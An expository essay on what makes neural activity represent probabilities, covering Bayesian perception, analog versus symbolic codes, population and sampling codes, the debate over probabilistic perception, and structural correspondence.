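# What makes a neural state represent probabilities

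## What it means to say that the brain represents probability

Brains have to work from incomplete and noisy signals. Many neuroscientists think the brain copes by representing probabilities. On this view, a pattern of activity in the visual system represents how likely each of several states of the world is, not just which one is most likely. This view is part of the broader Bayesian approach to perception, which, according to Gross in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, has arguably dominated the field in recent decades.

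Hardly anyone doubts that people and other animals take account of their uncertainty. When a visual judgment is hard, for example, both humans and monkeys will often pass up a large reward for a correct answer and take a smaller, certain one. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* that the controversy is over whether brains take account of uncertainty using probability distributions, which assign a probability to every possible value of a quantity, or using something cruder. Researchers now ask the same question about artificial neural networks.

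### A faint grating

In *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) use as their standard example a person judging the tilt of a grating, which is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes. The grating is faint and covered with random specks. They use this example because the light from the grating makes neurons in the eye fire, and the rest of the brain must estimate the tilt from that firing alone.

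Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) fire more at some tilts than at others. One may respond strongly to a vertical edge and hardly at all to a horizontal one. The response usually grows with contrast, the difference between the lightest and darkest parts of the image. *What Do Models of Visual Perception Tell Us about Visual Phenomenology?* (2022) explains that the response also varies between showings of the same grating. This variation is internal noise, and the specks on the screen are external noise. Because of both, gratings with different tilts can produce the same neural activity. The tilt is uncertain in the sense that the activity doesn't determine it. Noise is a common cause of uncertainty, but uncertainty can also arise without it, as when a crisp line drawing of a cube fits two different solid objects.

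Behaviour suggests that people often keep track of how uncertain an estimate is, rather than storing only a single value, called a point estimate. A driver may judge the car ahead to be equally far away at night and by day, but still stay further back at night, when the estimate is less certain.

Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, describe how the observer can do better by using probability theory. The observer needs a generative model, a set of assumptions about how the world produces the signals. One part of the model is the prior, which gives the probability of each tilt before the grating appears. The other part yields the likelihood, which is the probability of the received signal given each possible tilt. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. This gives the posterior, the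 probability of each tilt given the signal.

For example, suppose the observer has learned that tilts cluster around 10 degrees with a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) On this trial the neural activity amounts to a measurement of 14 degrees, and at this contrast measurements scatter around the true tilt with a variance of 3. Both curves are Gaussian, or bell-shaped. The table gives the height of each curve at four tilts, relative to that curve's own peak, and the product of the two heights.

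| Tilt | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 11° | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 12° | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 14° | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

The prior peaks at 10, the likelihood at 14, and their product at 11. For Gaussian curves, the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the measurement, each weighted by one divided by its variance. The weights here are 1 for the prior and 1/3 for the measurement, so the posterior mean is (1 × 10 + 1/3 × 14) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 11 degrees. The posterior variance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75, which is smaller than the variance of either the prior or the measurement because the two together narrow the possibilities more than either does alone. With a sharper grating, whose measurements had a variance of only 1/3, the same reading of 14 would give a posterior mean of 13 and a variance of 0.25.

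The variance matters when the observer's payoff depends on the answer. Suppose the observer can either declare that the tilt is below 12 degrees, winning one point if right and losing ten if wrong, or pass and score nothing. The point estimate of 11 is below 12, so on its own it gives no reason to pass. But the posterior gives a chance of about 12 percent that the tilt is above 12, so declaring would lose about 0.4 points on average and passing is better. If the penalty were only five points, declaring would be better, and the observer could work this out from the same posterior.

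Good choices do not prove that a system computed a posterior, though. Koblinger and colleagues stress that the best action is a function of the observations, so a system could go straight from signal to action. An observer with enough practice at the ten-point game might pass whenever a grating looks faint, without assigning a probability to anything. If the penalty changed, that observer would have to relearn the habit, while a system that had the posterior would only have to use it to choose a new action.

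### Vehicles, contents and decoders

The claim that neural activity represents the tilt relates a vehicle to a content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, such as a pattern of firing rates across a few hundred neurons. The content is what that state represents. A vehicle need not have the properties of its content. In a weather report, for example, the vehicle is dry ink on paper and the content is rain tomorrow.

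Sprevak (2020), in *Two Kinds of Information Processing in Cognition*, distinguishes two sorts of content a neural state might have. Categorical content commits to a single outcome or range of outcomes, such as a tilt of 11 degrees. Probabilistic content distributes probability over many outcomes, as the posterior in the example does. Sprevak holds that a representation is probabilistic because of its content alone, and that neither the physical make-up nor the formal structure of the vehicle determines which sort of content it has.

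There is some dispute about which part of a representation carries the probability. Gross describes a view on which it belongs to the attitude, the way a system holds a content, rather than to the content itself. Believing and wanting, for example, are different attitudes that can have the same content. On this view, a visual system might represent the tilt as above 12 degrees and give that content a weight of 0.12, much as a person has a credence (a degree of belief), without representing probabilities as such.

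Researchers cannot observe content directly, so they record activity and fit a decoder, a function that takes the activity as input and returns an estimate of the tilt, or of the uncertainty about it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four questions: whether a state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but a simple decoder that adds up weighted responses cannot extract it. Later stages of vision put the information into a form that such a decoder can read. Even there, the decoder's success shows only that the information is available in that format, not that anything downstream uses it.

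Researchers can make a further mistake with probabilities, which Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call the readout fallacy. Suppose a group of neurons carries only the measurement, 14 degrees, and the contrast of the grating, which fixes the measurement variance at 3. Researchers who know the right posteriors can train a flexible decoder to output a mean of 11 and a variance of 0.75 from this activity. But the decoder contains the prior and does the arithmetic, while the neurons only pass on their inputs. Those inputs always contain enough information to work out the posterior, given the right generative model.

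### Two kinds of probability and a mere correlate

The phrase "the probability in the neurons" can mean two quite different things, and Sprevak's paper is mainly about keeping them apart.

Suppose a V1 neuron fires within a tenth of a second on 80 percent of the trials that show a grating at 11 degrees. This probability of 0.8 describes how often a vehicle, the neuron's firing, accompanies a stimulus, and an experimenter finds it by counting trials. Suppose also that the posterior assigns a probability of 0.12 to tilts above 12 degrees. If the activity of some neurons represents that probability, then 0.12 is part of the activity's content, and counting spikes over many trials does not by itself reveal it.

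Sprevak gives three reasons why the two kinds of probability differ. First, they usually range over different outcomes, because a brain can represent things that could not happen and overlook things that could. Second, their values usually differ, because a brain's estimates may be wrong. Third, even if a creature's estimates were all perfect, one kind would still be an objective probability, such as a frequency, and the other a subjective one, a measure of expectation. The two may well be linked, however. If neurons follow a regular scheme for coding probabilities, an experimenter who knew the scheme might infer one kind from the other, but nobody yet knows what scheme the brain uses.

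Random firing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for representing a probability. It is not necessary because a spam filter can estimate how likely a message is to be junk while running on deterministic hardware. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people decide whether a faint stimulus is present, shows why it is not sufficient. Textbooks draw the model with two overlapping bell curves, but *What Do Models of Visual Perception Tell Us about Visual Phenomenology?* explains that these describe responses collected over many trials. On any one trial, the model's sensory stage contains a single number. In research on language, *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026) similarly contrasts the chance that WEAVER++, a model of speech production, will select a particular word with the probability that a particular word gave rise to an ambiguous input. Only the second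 concerns uncertainty about what the word was.

Some neural activity rises and falls with uncertainty without representing any probability, and is only a correlate of uncertainty. For example, lowering the contrast of the grating makes the observer less sure of the tilt, so any neuron that responds to contrast will also follow the uncertainty. Response variability is a more interesting candidate for representing uncertainty. In visual cortex it is greatest when there is no stimulus, and it declines as contrast, the size of the visible patch and attention increase. Because these increases all go with having more information about the scene, *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* proposes that variability represents uncertainty. The proposal may be right, but any number of such correlations would look the same if variability were a by-product.

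Correlates of uncertainty can also be poor guides to it on a single trial. In a model of how listeners locate sounds, *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits* found that the selectivity and overall strength of neurons' responses can correlate with average uncertainty but give poor estimates of uncertainty at a particular moment, which is the value a listener needs when acting immediately.

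For cases like contrast, Walker and colleagues recommend holding the suspect feature fixed and checking whether the activity still varies with uncertainty. Passing this check rules out one rival explanation at a time, but it doesn't show that the activity represents uncertainty rather than merely being sensitive to it. Gross, discussing an objection by the philosopher Ned Block, illustrates this difference with pea plants, whose roots respond to how variable the nutrients in the soil are.

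### Why uncertainty is an awkward thing to represent

Uncertainty about a grating's tilt depends on the signal and on what the observer assumes about tilts and noise, so it is not a property of the grating, as the tilt is. Walker and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty for the field. The variance of 0.75, for example, partly reflects the observer's assumptions. A second observer who received the same measurement but had no expectations about tilt would arrive at a mean of 14 and a variance of 3. The two observers differ in their uncertainty about the same stimulus, though neither has misread it.

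Experimenters therefore cannot set uncertainty directly, as they can tilt and contrast. They usually use a proxy instead. Some calculate how uncertain an ideal observer would be if it knew the true generative model and reasoned perfectly from the image. Real observers are generally less certain than this calculation implies, because they work from noisy neural responses. Other researchers infer uncertainty from behaviour, such as confidence ratings or decisions to pass, but people may report their own uncertainty inaccurately.

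Whether an observer's uncertainty is wrong also depends on the standard used to judge it. An observer who took the measurement variance to be 1, when it was really 3, would reach a posterior mean of 12 and a variance of 0.5. The observer would be overconfident given the true statistics of the task, but 0.5 is the correct variance given the observer's own assumptions. A neural state could therefore accurately represent the posterior that follows from an observer's assumptions even when those assumptions are wrong, so poor performance alone does not show that the state represents no probabilities.

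Whether anyone consciously feels this uncertainty is a different question, and a brain might represent probabilities that never enter experience.

### Four proposed conditions

Philosophers and neuroscientists have repeatedly proposed four conditions that would distinguish a representation of probability from a mere correlate of uncertainty. Some are better supported than others, and the first is hard to reconcile with Sprevak's view that content alone makes a representation probabilistic.

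1. The vehicle has a suitable form. It might resemble a written numeral, or it might vary by degrees with the probability, as in population codes, where many neurons carry a distribution together.
2. The neural states resemble probabilities in structure, so that relations among the states match relations among the probabilities they stand for.
3. The state has the function of carrying uncertainty about one feature, such as tilt, and not contrast or some other quantity that varies with it.
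4. Later processes use the state as a probability. In the grating example they would give the measurement of 14 degrees a quarter of the total weight because its variance is 3, and they would handle the same uncertainty consistently when the task changed.

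## Symbolic and analog ways to represent a probability

A forecaster can report the same 70 percent chance of rain by printing the numeral 0.7 or by shading seven-tenths of a bar. The numeral is a symbolic representation because its form bears no systematic resemblance to the probability. The bar is an analog representation because one of its quantities, the shaded length, varies systematically with the probability.

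The first of the four proposed conditions is that the vehicle has a suitable form. Most neural proposals resemble the analog bar, since they tie probability to how much neurons fire or how much their firing fluctuates. Some theories of thought are closer to the symbolic numeral.

### Numerals and programs

Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, uses thermometers to explain the contrast. A column of liquid 74 centimetres high is taller than one of 73 centimetres, whereas the digits "74" are only a different sequence from the digits "73". A probability can be represented in either way. Numerals follow rules, since a digit's place affects its value, but nothing on the page has to grow as the probability grows. For example, the numeral 0.69 is longer than 0.7 but stands for a smaller probability.

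A brain could represent probabilities symbolically without containing digits or storing the theory of probability. One pattern of firing could stand for 0.7 and an unrelated pattern for 0.8, as long as later processes treated each pattern appropriately. Lippl and colleagues reject a definition on which a system represents probabilities only if it uses the mathematical tools that define them, because that definition would cover people who think explicitly about probability but would probably exclude most of the cases that interest neuroscientists.

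The probabilistic language of thought hypothesis, a more ambitious symbolic proposal, builds on the older idea that people think in an internal medium structured like sentences. Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, gives the usual argument for this older idea. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F, and this would be explained if thoughts had reusable parts, as sentences do. The cognitive scientists Noah Goodman, Joshua Tenenbaum and their colleagues added chance to this idea by treating concepts as parts of a computer program that makes random choices.

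For the faint grating, such a program might have two lines. The first draws a tilt at random from a bell curve centred on 10 degrees with a variance of 1. The second draws a measurement from a bell curve centred on that tilt with a variance of 3. To infer the tilt from a measurement of 14 degrees, the system could run the program many times and keep only the runs in which the measurement was very close to 14. The tilts in those runs would average about 11 degrees with a variance of about 0.75, matching the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

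The program is symbolic, but neither of its lines contains that posterior. The collection of runs represents it through the frequency of each tilt, which increases with the tilt's probability. The proposal therefore combines symbolic and analog representation. It is mainly a claim about thought and leaves open how neurons would store or run the program.

### Three conceptions of "analog"

Philosophers have defined "analog" in dozens of ways, which Beck sorts into three conceptions. On the continuous conception, a representation is analog if there is always another possible state between any two of its possible states. On the practical conception, a representation is analog if there is a limit to how precisely anyone can read or copy it. On the mirroring conception, a representation is analog if it preserves the structure of what it represents, so that, for example, more of one quantity stands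 for more of another.

A representation can be analog on one of the three conceptions but not on the others. If the forecaster's bar consists of ten boxes and the forecaster always shades whole boxes, the bar is no longer continuous, and anyone can copy it perfectly by counting. But more shaded boxes still stand for a higher probability, so the bar remains analog on the mirroring conception.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke applies a version of the practical conception to perception. People can recognise three strokes on a page at a glance, but they cannot tell 29 from 28 without counting, so Peacocke takes the perception of 29 strokes to have analog content. Beck objects that recognition comes in degrees. Over enough trials, people should distinguish 28 strokes from 29 slightly more often than chance, so any sharp line between analog and digital would depend on an arbitrary threshold.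 Beck still thinks something like the practical conception suits the contents of perception, while the mirroring conception suits its vehicles.

The mirroring conception is also the most useful one for neural codes. Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that come in whole numbers. A spike count therefore cannot be analog on the continuous conception, however closely it follows a probability.

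### Magnitudes or rules of interpretation

In *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, Maley precisely defines the mirroring idea in three parts. First, the representation has a property whose amount specifies the amount of the thing represented, as the height of the liquid specifies the temperature. Second, the property never falls as the represented quantity rises, which preserves the order of the amounts. Third, the representation has a resolution, which is 0.1 for the bar of ten boxes. A change in the quantity smaller than the resolution may leave the property unchanged, but any change in the property reflects a change in the quantity.

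Maley adds that the order has to be the natural one, from less to more. Otherwise, someone could pair temperatures with heights at random, invent a relation among the heights that matched the pairing, and claim that the pairing preserved structure.

This account extends to representations with several dimensions. In a greyscale photograph, the grey level at each point varies with the light at the corresponding point in the scene, and positions in the photograph preserve positions in the scene. Similarly, in a posterior drawn as a curve, height varies with probability and position along the axis varies with tilt. Philosophers call maps structural representations because relations among the parts of a map match relations among the places. Maley argues that structural representation and analog representation are the same thing, so a map represents in the same way as a thermometer, but in more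 dimensions.

Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022), in *The Structure of Analog Representation*, agree that analog representation involves a correspondence between structures, but they think the rule that assigns contents to vehicles is what makes a system analog. They compare two maps, each of which uses 100 shades of red for 100 population densities. The first map has one rule, that darker shades stand for denser populations. The second has a list that assigns a density to each shade separately, and these densities happen to match the first map's. Lee and colleagues consider the first map analog and the second symbolic. Maley's definition does not distinguish them, because it requires only that the right relationship hold, however it comes about.

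On the rule-based account, a representation can be more or less analog, and one system can mix symbolic and analog forms. Lee and colleagues imagine a code in which ten letters serve as symbols for ten cities, and the size of each letter (small, medium or large) is an analog representation of the city's population.

Lee and colleagues also deny that structural and analog representation are the same. They consider a mercury thermometer a prime example of analog representation but not a structural representation, because people who read it do not normally process relations between pairs of mercury heights. They also think a structural representation must have parts that are themselves representations. They and Maley disagree partly about whether a definition of structural representation should mention how the representation is used. Maley prefers to define the representation first and treat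 the operations on it separately.

Rules of interpretation matter more when the vehicle is a brain state, because a brain has no written instructions for reading its activity. If it has such a rule, the rule presumably lies in the processes that receive the activity. For example, two circuits might respond to the same neurons, one having learned separately what to do at each of 100 levels of firing and the other responding in proportion to the level. Applied to this case, the account by Lee and colleagues suggests that the same firing is symbolic for the first circuit and analog for the second.

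Researchers could tell the two circuits apart by producing a level of firing that was new to both. The proportional circuit would respond appropriately straight away, while the other would have to learn how to respond. Lee and colleagues make a related point that analog maps are easier to learn because one rule covers many cases, while symbolic maps are easier to revise one entry at a time. So on their account, recordings from the neurons alone may not establish which form a representation has.

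### Population codes

Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?*, wrote their paper as a collaboration between supporters of rival neural codes. One of these is the probabilistic population code, which specifies a distribution of this form:

p(s|r) ∝ exp(Σ rᵢhᵢ(s))

Here s is a possible tilt, rᵢ is the number of spikes from neuron i in a short period, and hᵢ(s) is how much each of those spikes adds to the logarithm of the probability of s. The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling.

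For example, suppose each neuron fires most at a preferred tilt, sᵢ, and its average response falls off on either side along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. Suppose also that the preferred tilts are evenly spaced, the neurons vary independently with Poisson noise, and every tilt is equally likely beforehand. Then, apart from a constant, hᵢ(s) = −(s − sᵢ)²/(2 × 20²).

Adding up these terms gives a Gaussian posterior. Each spike acts as one measurement of the tilt with a variance of 20² = 400. The posterior mean is the average of the neurons' preferred tilts, counting each neuron once per spike, and the posterior variance is 400 divided by the total number of spikes. The table shows responses to a faint grating and a clear one. Negative numbers are tilts to the other side of vertical. Neurons whose preferred tilts aren't listed stay silent.

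| Neuron's preferred tilt | Spikes, faint grating | Spikes, clear grating |
|---|---|---|
| −20° | 2 | 8 |
| 0° | 6 | 24 |
| 20° | 6 | 24 |
| 40° | 2 | 8 |
| **Total spikes** | 16 | 64 |
| **Posterior mean** | 10° | 10° |
| **Posterior standard deviation** | 5° | 2.5° |

With 16 spikes the posterior variance is 400/16 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5 degrees. With 64 spikes the variance is 6.25 and the standard deviation is 2.5 degrees. The mean stays the same because the pattern across neurons has the same shape.

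The code also encodes the relative probabilities of particular tilts. With 16 spikes, the log probability of 10 degrees exceeds that of 20 degrees by 2, which makes 10 degrees about seven times as likely. With 64 spikes, the difference is 8, and 10 degrees is about 3,000 times as likely. In each case, the difference is a weighted sum of the spike counts, which a downstream neuron could compute with fixed input weights.

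This format makes it easy to combine evidence. Suppose a second group of neurons with the same preferred tilts responds to the feel of the same edge, and fires 48 spikes centred on 14 degrees. Adding the two groups' spikes, neuron by neuron, gives 64 spikes centred on 13 degrees with a standard deviation of 2.5. Multiplying the two distributions gives the same answer. Other operations are harder. Haefner and colleagues give the example of marginalization, which means finding the probability of one variable by summing over all the values of another. It requires nonlinear operations such as dividing one neuron's response by the activity of others.

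By Maley's definition, the total number of spikes is an analog representation of precision, which is one divided by the variance. The smallest step is one spike, and going from 16 spikes to 17 lowers the standard deviation from 5 degrees to 4.85. By Lee and colleagues' account, the code may be partly symbolic and partly analog. If later circuits have learned a separate weight for each neuron, which neuron fires is symbolic, like the letter that names a city, and how much it fires is analog, like the letter's size. If those circuits instead use an orderly layout of preferred tilts, both could be analog.

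Haefner and colleagues also describe distributed distributional codes, in which activity is tied to probabilities instead of their logarithms. Each neuron's firing rate is the average of its responses to all possible tilts, weighted by the probability of each tilt. If the neurons are those in the table, uncertainty lowers the peak of the activity and spreads it over more neurons, while the total stays the same. This is also an analog code, but a researcher who measured certainty by total spikes would miss the uncertainty.

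### Sampling codes

In a neural sampling code, activity at any one moment represents a single possible value, and the values over a longer period represent the distribution. These values are samples, meaning the circuit produces each one with a frequency that matches its posterior probability.

The posterior in the grating example has a mean of 11 degrees and a variance of 0.75. Over eight short periods, a circuit sampling from it might produce activity that stands for tilts of 11.4, 9.9, 11.2, 12.5, 10.3, 10.1, 11.9 and 10.7 degrees. These average 11, and their variance is about 0.73. One of the eight, or 12.5 percent, is above 12 degrees, close to the 12 percent probability that the posterior gives to tilts above 12 degrees. Such a close match would be lucky with so few samples, but the match tends to improve as samples accumulate.

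Haefner and colleagues describe one simple way for a circuit to produce such samples. At each step, the activity moves towards more probable values and also receives a random push, whose typical size does not depend on the posterior. When the posterior is narrow, a strong pull towards the mean keeps the activity close to it, but when the posterior is broad, the pull is weaker and the same pushes carry the activity further. The activity therefore varies more over time when the system is more uncertain.

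The sample may be a neuron's voltage, its firing rate, or the presence or absence of a spike. In the last case, a spike might mean that an edge is present and silence that it is absent. If the posterior probability of an edge were 0.8, the neuron would fire in about 80 percent of the short periods. The frequency of the vehicle would then match the probability it represents, although the two kinds of probability that Sprevak distinguishes usually differ.

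Sampling codes represent probability in an analog way because neural activity spends a larger share of time near more probable values and varies more when the posterior is wider. The individual samples need not be analog. A firing rate that rises with the represented value is analog, but a spike that only stands for "edge present" is closer to a symbol, so a sampling code that uses such spikes is mixed.

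This format requires either time to produce several samples or additional neurons to produce them in parallel. A later circuit that receives only the first sample, 11.4, has no information about how uncertain that value is. *The case against full probability distributions in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2017) points out that a single sample is equivalent to a point estimate.

### Codes for a mean and a variance

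A brain could also represent only a few parameters of the distribution. One signal might vary with the estimated tilt and another with the variance. If both signals are firing rates that rise with the quantities they represent, the code is analog. If the second signal instead had three unrelated patterns for "low", "medium" and "high" variance, the code would be part analog and part symbolic.

The mean and standard deviation fully determine a Gaussian posterior, but not one with two peaks. Suppose the observer knows that the tilt is very close to either 10 or 50 degrees, with equal probability. The mean is then 30 degrees and the standard deviation is about 20. A later process that had only these numbers and assumed a Gaussian would treat 30 degrees as the most likely tilt, even though the observer has practically ruled it out.

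Using many neurons does not necessarily avoid this problem. In the population code above, every hᵢ(s) is a quadratic function of tilt, so the posterior is always Gaussian, however many neurons there are. If the neurons that prefer 10 and 50 degrees each fired eight spikes, the formula would give a mean of 30 degrees and a standard deviation of 5. The population still carries only a mean and a variance, in a different format. Neurons with other response curves could carry more complicated distributions.

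### How much must the brain represent?

Researchers disagree about how much of a distribution the brain has to represent for perception to count as probabilistic. Rahnev distinguishes five possibilities for the information that reaches the stage at which a person makes a decision. In the case of a bar moving in a direction of 70 degrees, they are:

1. A single point estimate of 70 degrees.
2. The estimate, along with related quantities such as how long the decision took and how attentive the observer was.
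3. The estimate, along with the activity level of the neurons that favour it.
4. The estimate, along with a measure of spread, such as 70 degrees plus or minus 30.
5. The full distribution over directions.

Rahnev argues that the evidence rules out only the possibility that the brain represents a single point estimate. Supporters of full distributions often cite experiments in which people combine sight and touch to judge the length of a bar, and give more weight to the more reliable sense. But this weighting requires only a mean and a standard deviation for each sense. Even a point estimate and the height of the curve at that point might be enough, because the peak height of a bell curve with a total area of one determines its width.

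Rahnev also gives reasons to doubt that full distributions reach the decision stage. People often give one sense too much weight, make too little use of prior information from experimenters, and are overconfident or underconfident. Real scenes are so complicated that the brain would need shortcuts anyway. People's judgments also get closer to optimal with practice, as they would if people were learning how much to trust cues such as decision time.

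Janneke Jehee and Rachel Denison, who defend the view that perception is probabilistic, answer part of this case in *Is perception probabilistic?*, which they wrote with two sceptics, Dobromir Rahnev and Ned Block. Jehee and Denison reply that such errors can come from an approximate generative model, which practice could then improve. This seems right, so errors alone do little to distinguish the five possibilities. Rahnev's more persuasive point is that most of the evidence requires no more than a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty.

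Jehee and Denison accept that evidence for full distributions has to go beyond Gaussian cases, because two numbers are enough to describe a Gaussian. They cite studies in which people appear to use non-Gaussian priors when judging orientation or speed. They also note that people account for the light on a surface when judging its colour, and that these factors are unlikely to combine in a Gaussian way. They concede that the brain might use such detailed information only within perceptual circuits and pass a summary to later stages, but they think it more plausible that the whole cortex works in a similar way.

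Posteriors with two or three peaks and choices among three or more options offer a more direct test. In the two-peak example, a person with the full distribution could use the fact that 50 degrees is the only serious alternative to 10, while a person with only a best guess and a measure of uncertainty could not. Rahnev and colleagues describe the results so far as mixed, with some experiments suggesting that only one interpretation is available and others suggesting several. Chetverikov and Kristjánsson (2022), in *Probabilistic representations as building blocks for higher-level vision*, offer further evidence for distributions, which they recovered from people's searches for an odd item among distractors. However, the variation in colour across distractors is a fact about the display, so knowing it may not be the same as being uncertain about the colour of one item.

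Part of the dispute is about definitions, so no experimental result could settle it. Jehee and Denison count a neural state as probabilistic if the likelihood or posterior is a function of the neural response and later areas can use that information. Rahnev and Block call a similar condition "weak probabilistic perception", and they think it is almost trivially true. In their version, an experimenter defines a distribution over some narrow set of stimuli and finds that behaviour depends on more than one summary of it. Strong probabilistic perception requires the brain itself to define a distribution over everything it can perceive that satisfies the axioms of probability: no probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to one, and the probability that one of several exclusive outcomes occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities.

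To show how little the weak version requires, Rahnev and Block imagine a single-celled organism with two sensors. The first detects a chemical from food. The second detects another chemical, whose concentration happens to correlate with the first sensor's precision. The organism approaches whenever the sum of the two signals exceeds a threshold. An experimenter could describe it as approaching only when it is sure that food is there, but the organism has no model of where food might be.

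This example is a good objection to the weak definition, but the strong definition may be too strict. Perception could be probabilistic for tilt and motion without being probabilistic for every object a person can learn to recognise. It is also unclear whether the axioms should apply to the vehicle or to the content. The shares of time in a sampling code satisfy them automatically. The spike counts in a population code do not sum to one, but they can still represent a distribution that satisfies the axioms, just as the ink in a printed table of probabilities can.

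Rahnev and Block also suggest that some perceptual computations may rely on as little as one spike per neuron, which they think would make it difficult to construct a distribution. In the population code above, though, precision depends on the total number of spikes, so 16 neurons that fired once each would still give a standard deviation of 5 degrees.

The hardest case to classify is a best guess with a measure of uncertainty attached. Rahnev and Block favour this account of perception and deny that it involves probabilities. But Rahnev reports that the neuroscientist Wei Ji Ma counts computation as probabilistic if it uses at least two moments of the distribution, such as its mean and variance. The two sides could agree about every signal in the brain and still disagree about whether this case is probabilistic. For this sort of reason, a contributor to the Vision Sciences Society's *The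 probabilistic nature of vision* has given up on asking whether perception is probabilistic, and proposes asking how complex perceptual representations are. That question is easier to test, but it does not replace the original one because, as Rahnev and Block note, a complex representation need not involve probabilities, and a few numbers can be enough to specify a distribution.

### What the choice of form settles

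The form of a code determines which computations are easy. Population codes make it easy to multiply distributions, while sampling codes make it easy to find averages, since a later circuit only has to average the samples. Form also affects how quickly information about uncertainty becomes available and how much an error changes the represented value. One missing spike out of 16 barely changes the represented precision, but one wrong digit can turn 0.9 into 0.1.

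Different forms also lead to different predictions, but only once researchers have specified which variable the activity represents. Haefner and colleagues give an example from the primary visual cortex. If neurons there produced samples of a grating's tilt, their response curves should become narrower as contrast rises and the tilt becomes more certain. Instead, the curves keep roughly the same shape and grow taller, which is approximately what sampling predicts if the neurons produce samples of how strongly small striped patches are present in the image. A 2018 study that Haefner and colleagues cite found that a sampling code for such patches looks like a population code when researchers interpret it as a code for tilt, so the form of the same activity can depend on which variable they consider.

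A suitable form also does not show that a state represents anything. Maley makes this point explicitly with a statue of Nikola Tesla in his office. The statue's temperature probably rises and falls with the air temperature but does not represent it. Similarly, the spike total in the population code rises and falls with the precision of the posterior, but also with the contrast.

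## Structural resemblance between neural states and probabilities

The second proposed condition is that neural states resemble probabilities in structure. If any resemblance counted, this condition would admit far too much. A statue's temperature rises and falls with the air's, so the two resemble each other in structure, but the statue doesn't represent the air's temperature. The condition must therefore specify which resemblances count and which features of probability they have to match.

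### Structural correspondence

Suppose a grating can have three tilts (left, vertical and right), and the posterior gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose also that the brain has one neuron for each tilt, and that ranking the neurons by firing rate gives the same order as ranking their tilts by probability. Then if one neuron fires faster than another, its tilt is more probable.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls this kind of match a structural correspondence, meaning a mapping that preserves relations. Let V be a relation among vehicles, let H be a relation among the things they might represent, and let f be a function that assigns one of those things to each vehicle. V corresponds to H if, for every pair of vehicles:

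V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

The double arrow means that the two sides are either both true or both false. In the example, V is "fires faster than", H is "is more probable than", and f pairs each neuron with its tilt. The definition extends to relations among three or more items and to operations such as addition.

The standard objection is that such correspondences are too easy to find. Suppose the neurons for left, vertical and right fire at 40, 5 and 10 spikes per second. "Fires faster than" now fails to match the order of the probabilities. But a relation, in the minimal sense, is just a list of ordered pairs, so someone could define a new relation V that holds between the neurons for right and vertical, right and left, and vertical and left, and between no others. V matches the order of the probabilities. A relation like this can be defined for any structure and any large enough set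 of vehicles. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the British surveyed the country.

One response is to allow only natural relations, in line with Maley's requirement that the order be natural. Shea thinks this is too demanding, and that we would still need a reason to exclude non-natural relations.

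### Correspondences that a system can exploit

Shea looks for the reason in what a correspondence can do for the system that has it. The main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation. Each place cell there fires when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. Before the rat sets off, these cells often fire in the order of a route that leads to food. Shea supposes that the rat finds a short route by picking the shortest such sequence. If so, the rat uses one cell's activation of another as a stand-in for nearness.

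Shea calls a structural correspondence exploitable if later processing responds systematically to the relation among the vehicles, and the relation among the things represented matters to the system's tasks, which may come from evolution, learning or design. The correspondence between a rat's place cells and places meets both requirements, because the rat's brain responds to which cells activate which, and the nearness of places matters for reaching food. The cells' colours might also correspond to something, but the rat's brain doesn't respond to them. An exploitable correspondence gives the vehicles content when it helps explain how the system succeeds at its tasks.

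Requiring that a system use the resemblance answers the objection that resemblances are too easy to find. No circuit responds to an arbitrary list of neuron pairs, just as no surveyor could find a town using pebbles arbitrarily matched to places. The requirement also excludes a statue that warms and cools with the air, unless somebody uses it as a thermometer.

A circuit that had learned a separate reaction to each firing rate could react to rates of 40, 5 and 10 as if they were 10, 30 and 60, which might seem to make the arbitrary relation count after all. The psychologist Randy Gallistel accepts correspondences that exist only through an interpretive code of this kind. Shea rejects them because he requires the relation among the vehicles to exist independently of how later processes react to them. Otherwise, any set of symbols with a look-up table would qualify.

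If structural resemblance, as Shea restricts it, were required of all representations of probability, symbolic ones would fail the requirement. Shea does not treat it as a general requirement, and also allows a state to represent a whole distribution because of what the state correlates with. It seems better to treat structural resemblance as one way to represent probabilities, and perhaps the most likely way for neurons whose signals vary by degree.

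### Are structural representations just detectors?

A detector, such as a smoke alarm, represents a condition because its states correlate with that condition. Some detectors have many states, whose order matches the order of the conditions they detect, so structural representations may just be elaborate detectors.

Shea distinguishes structural representations from organised systems of signs by asking whether relations between vehicles are used within a single episode of behaviour. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where nectar is, and the dances vary in an orderly way with the direction of the nectar. But a bee that follows a dance uses only that dance and does not compare it with others, so Shea calls the dances an organised system of signs. A rat, by contrast, does use relations between vehicles when it compares routes with its place cells.

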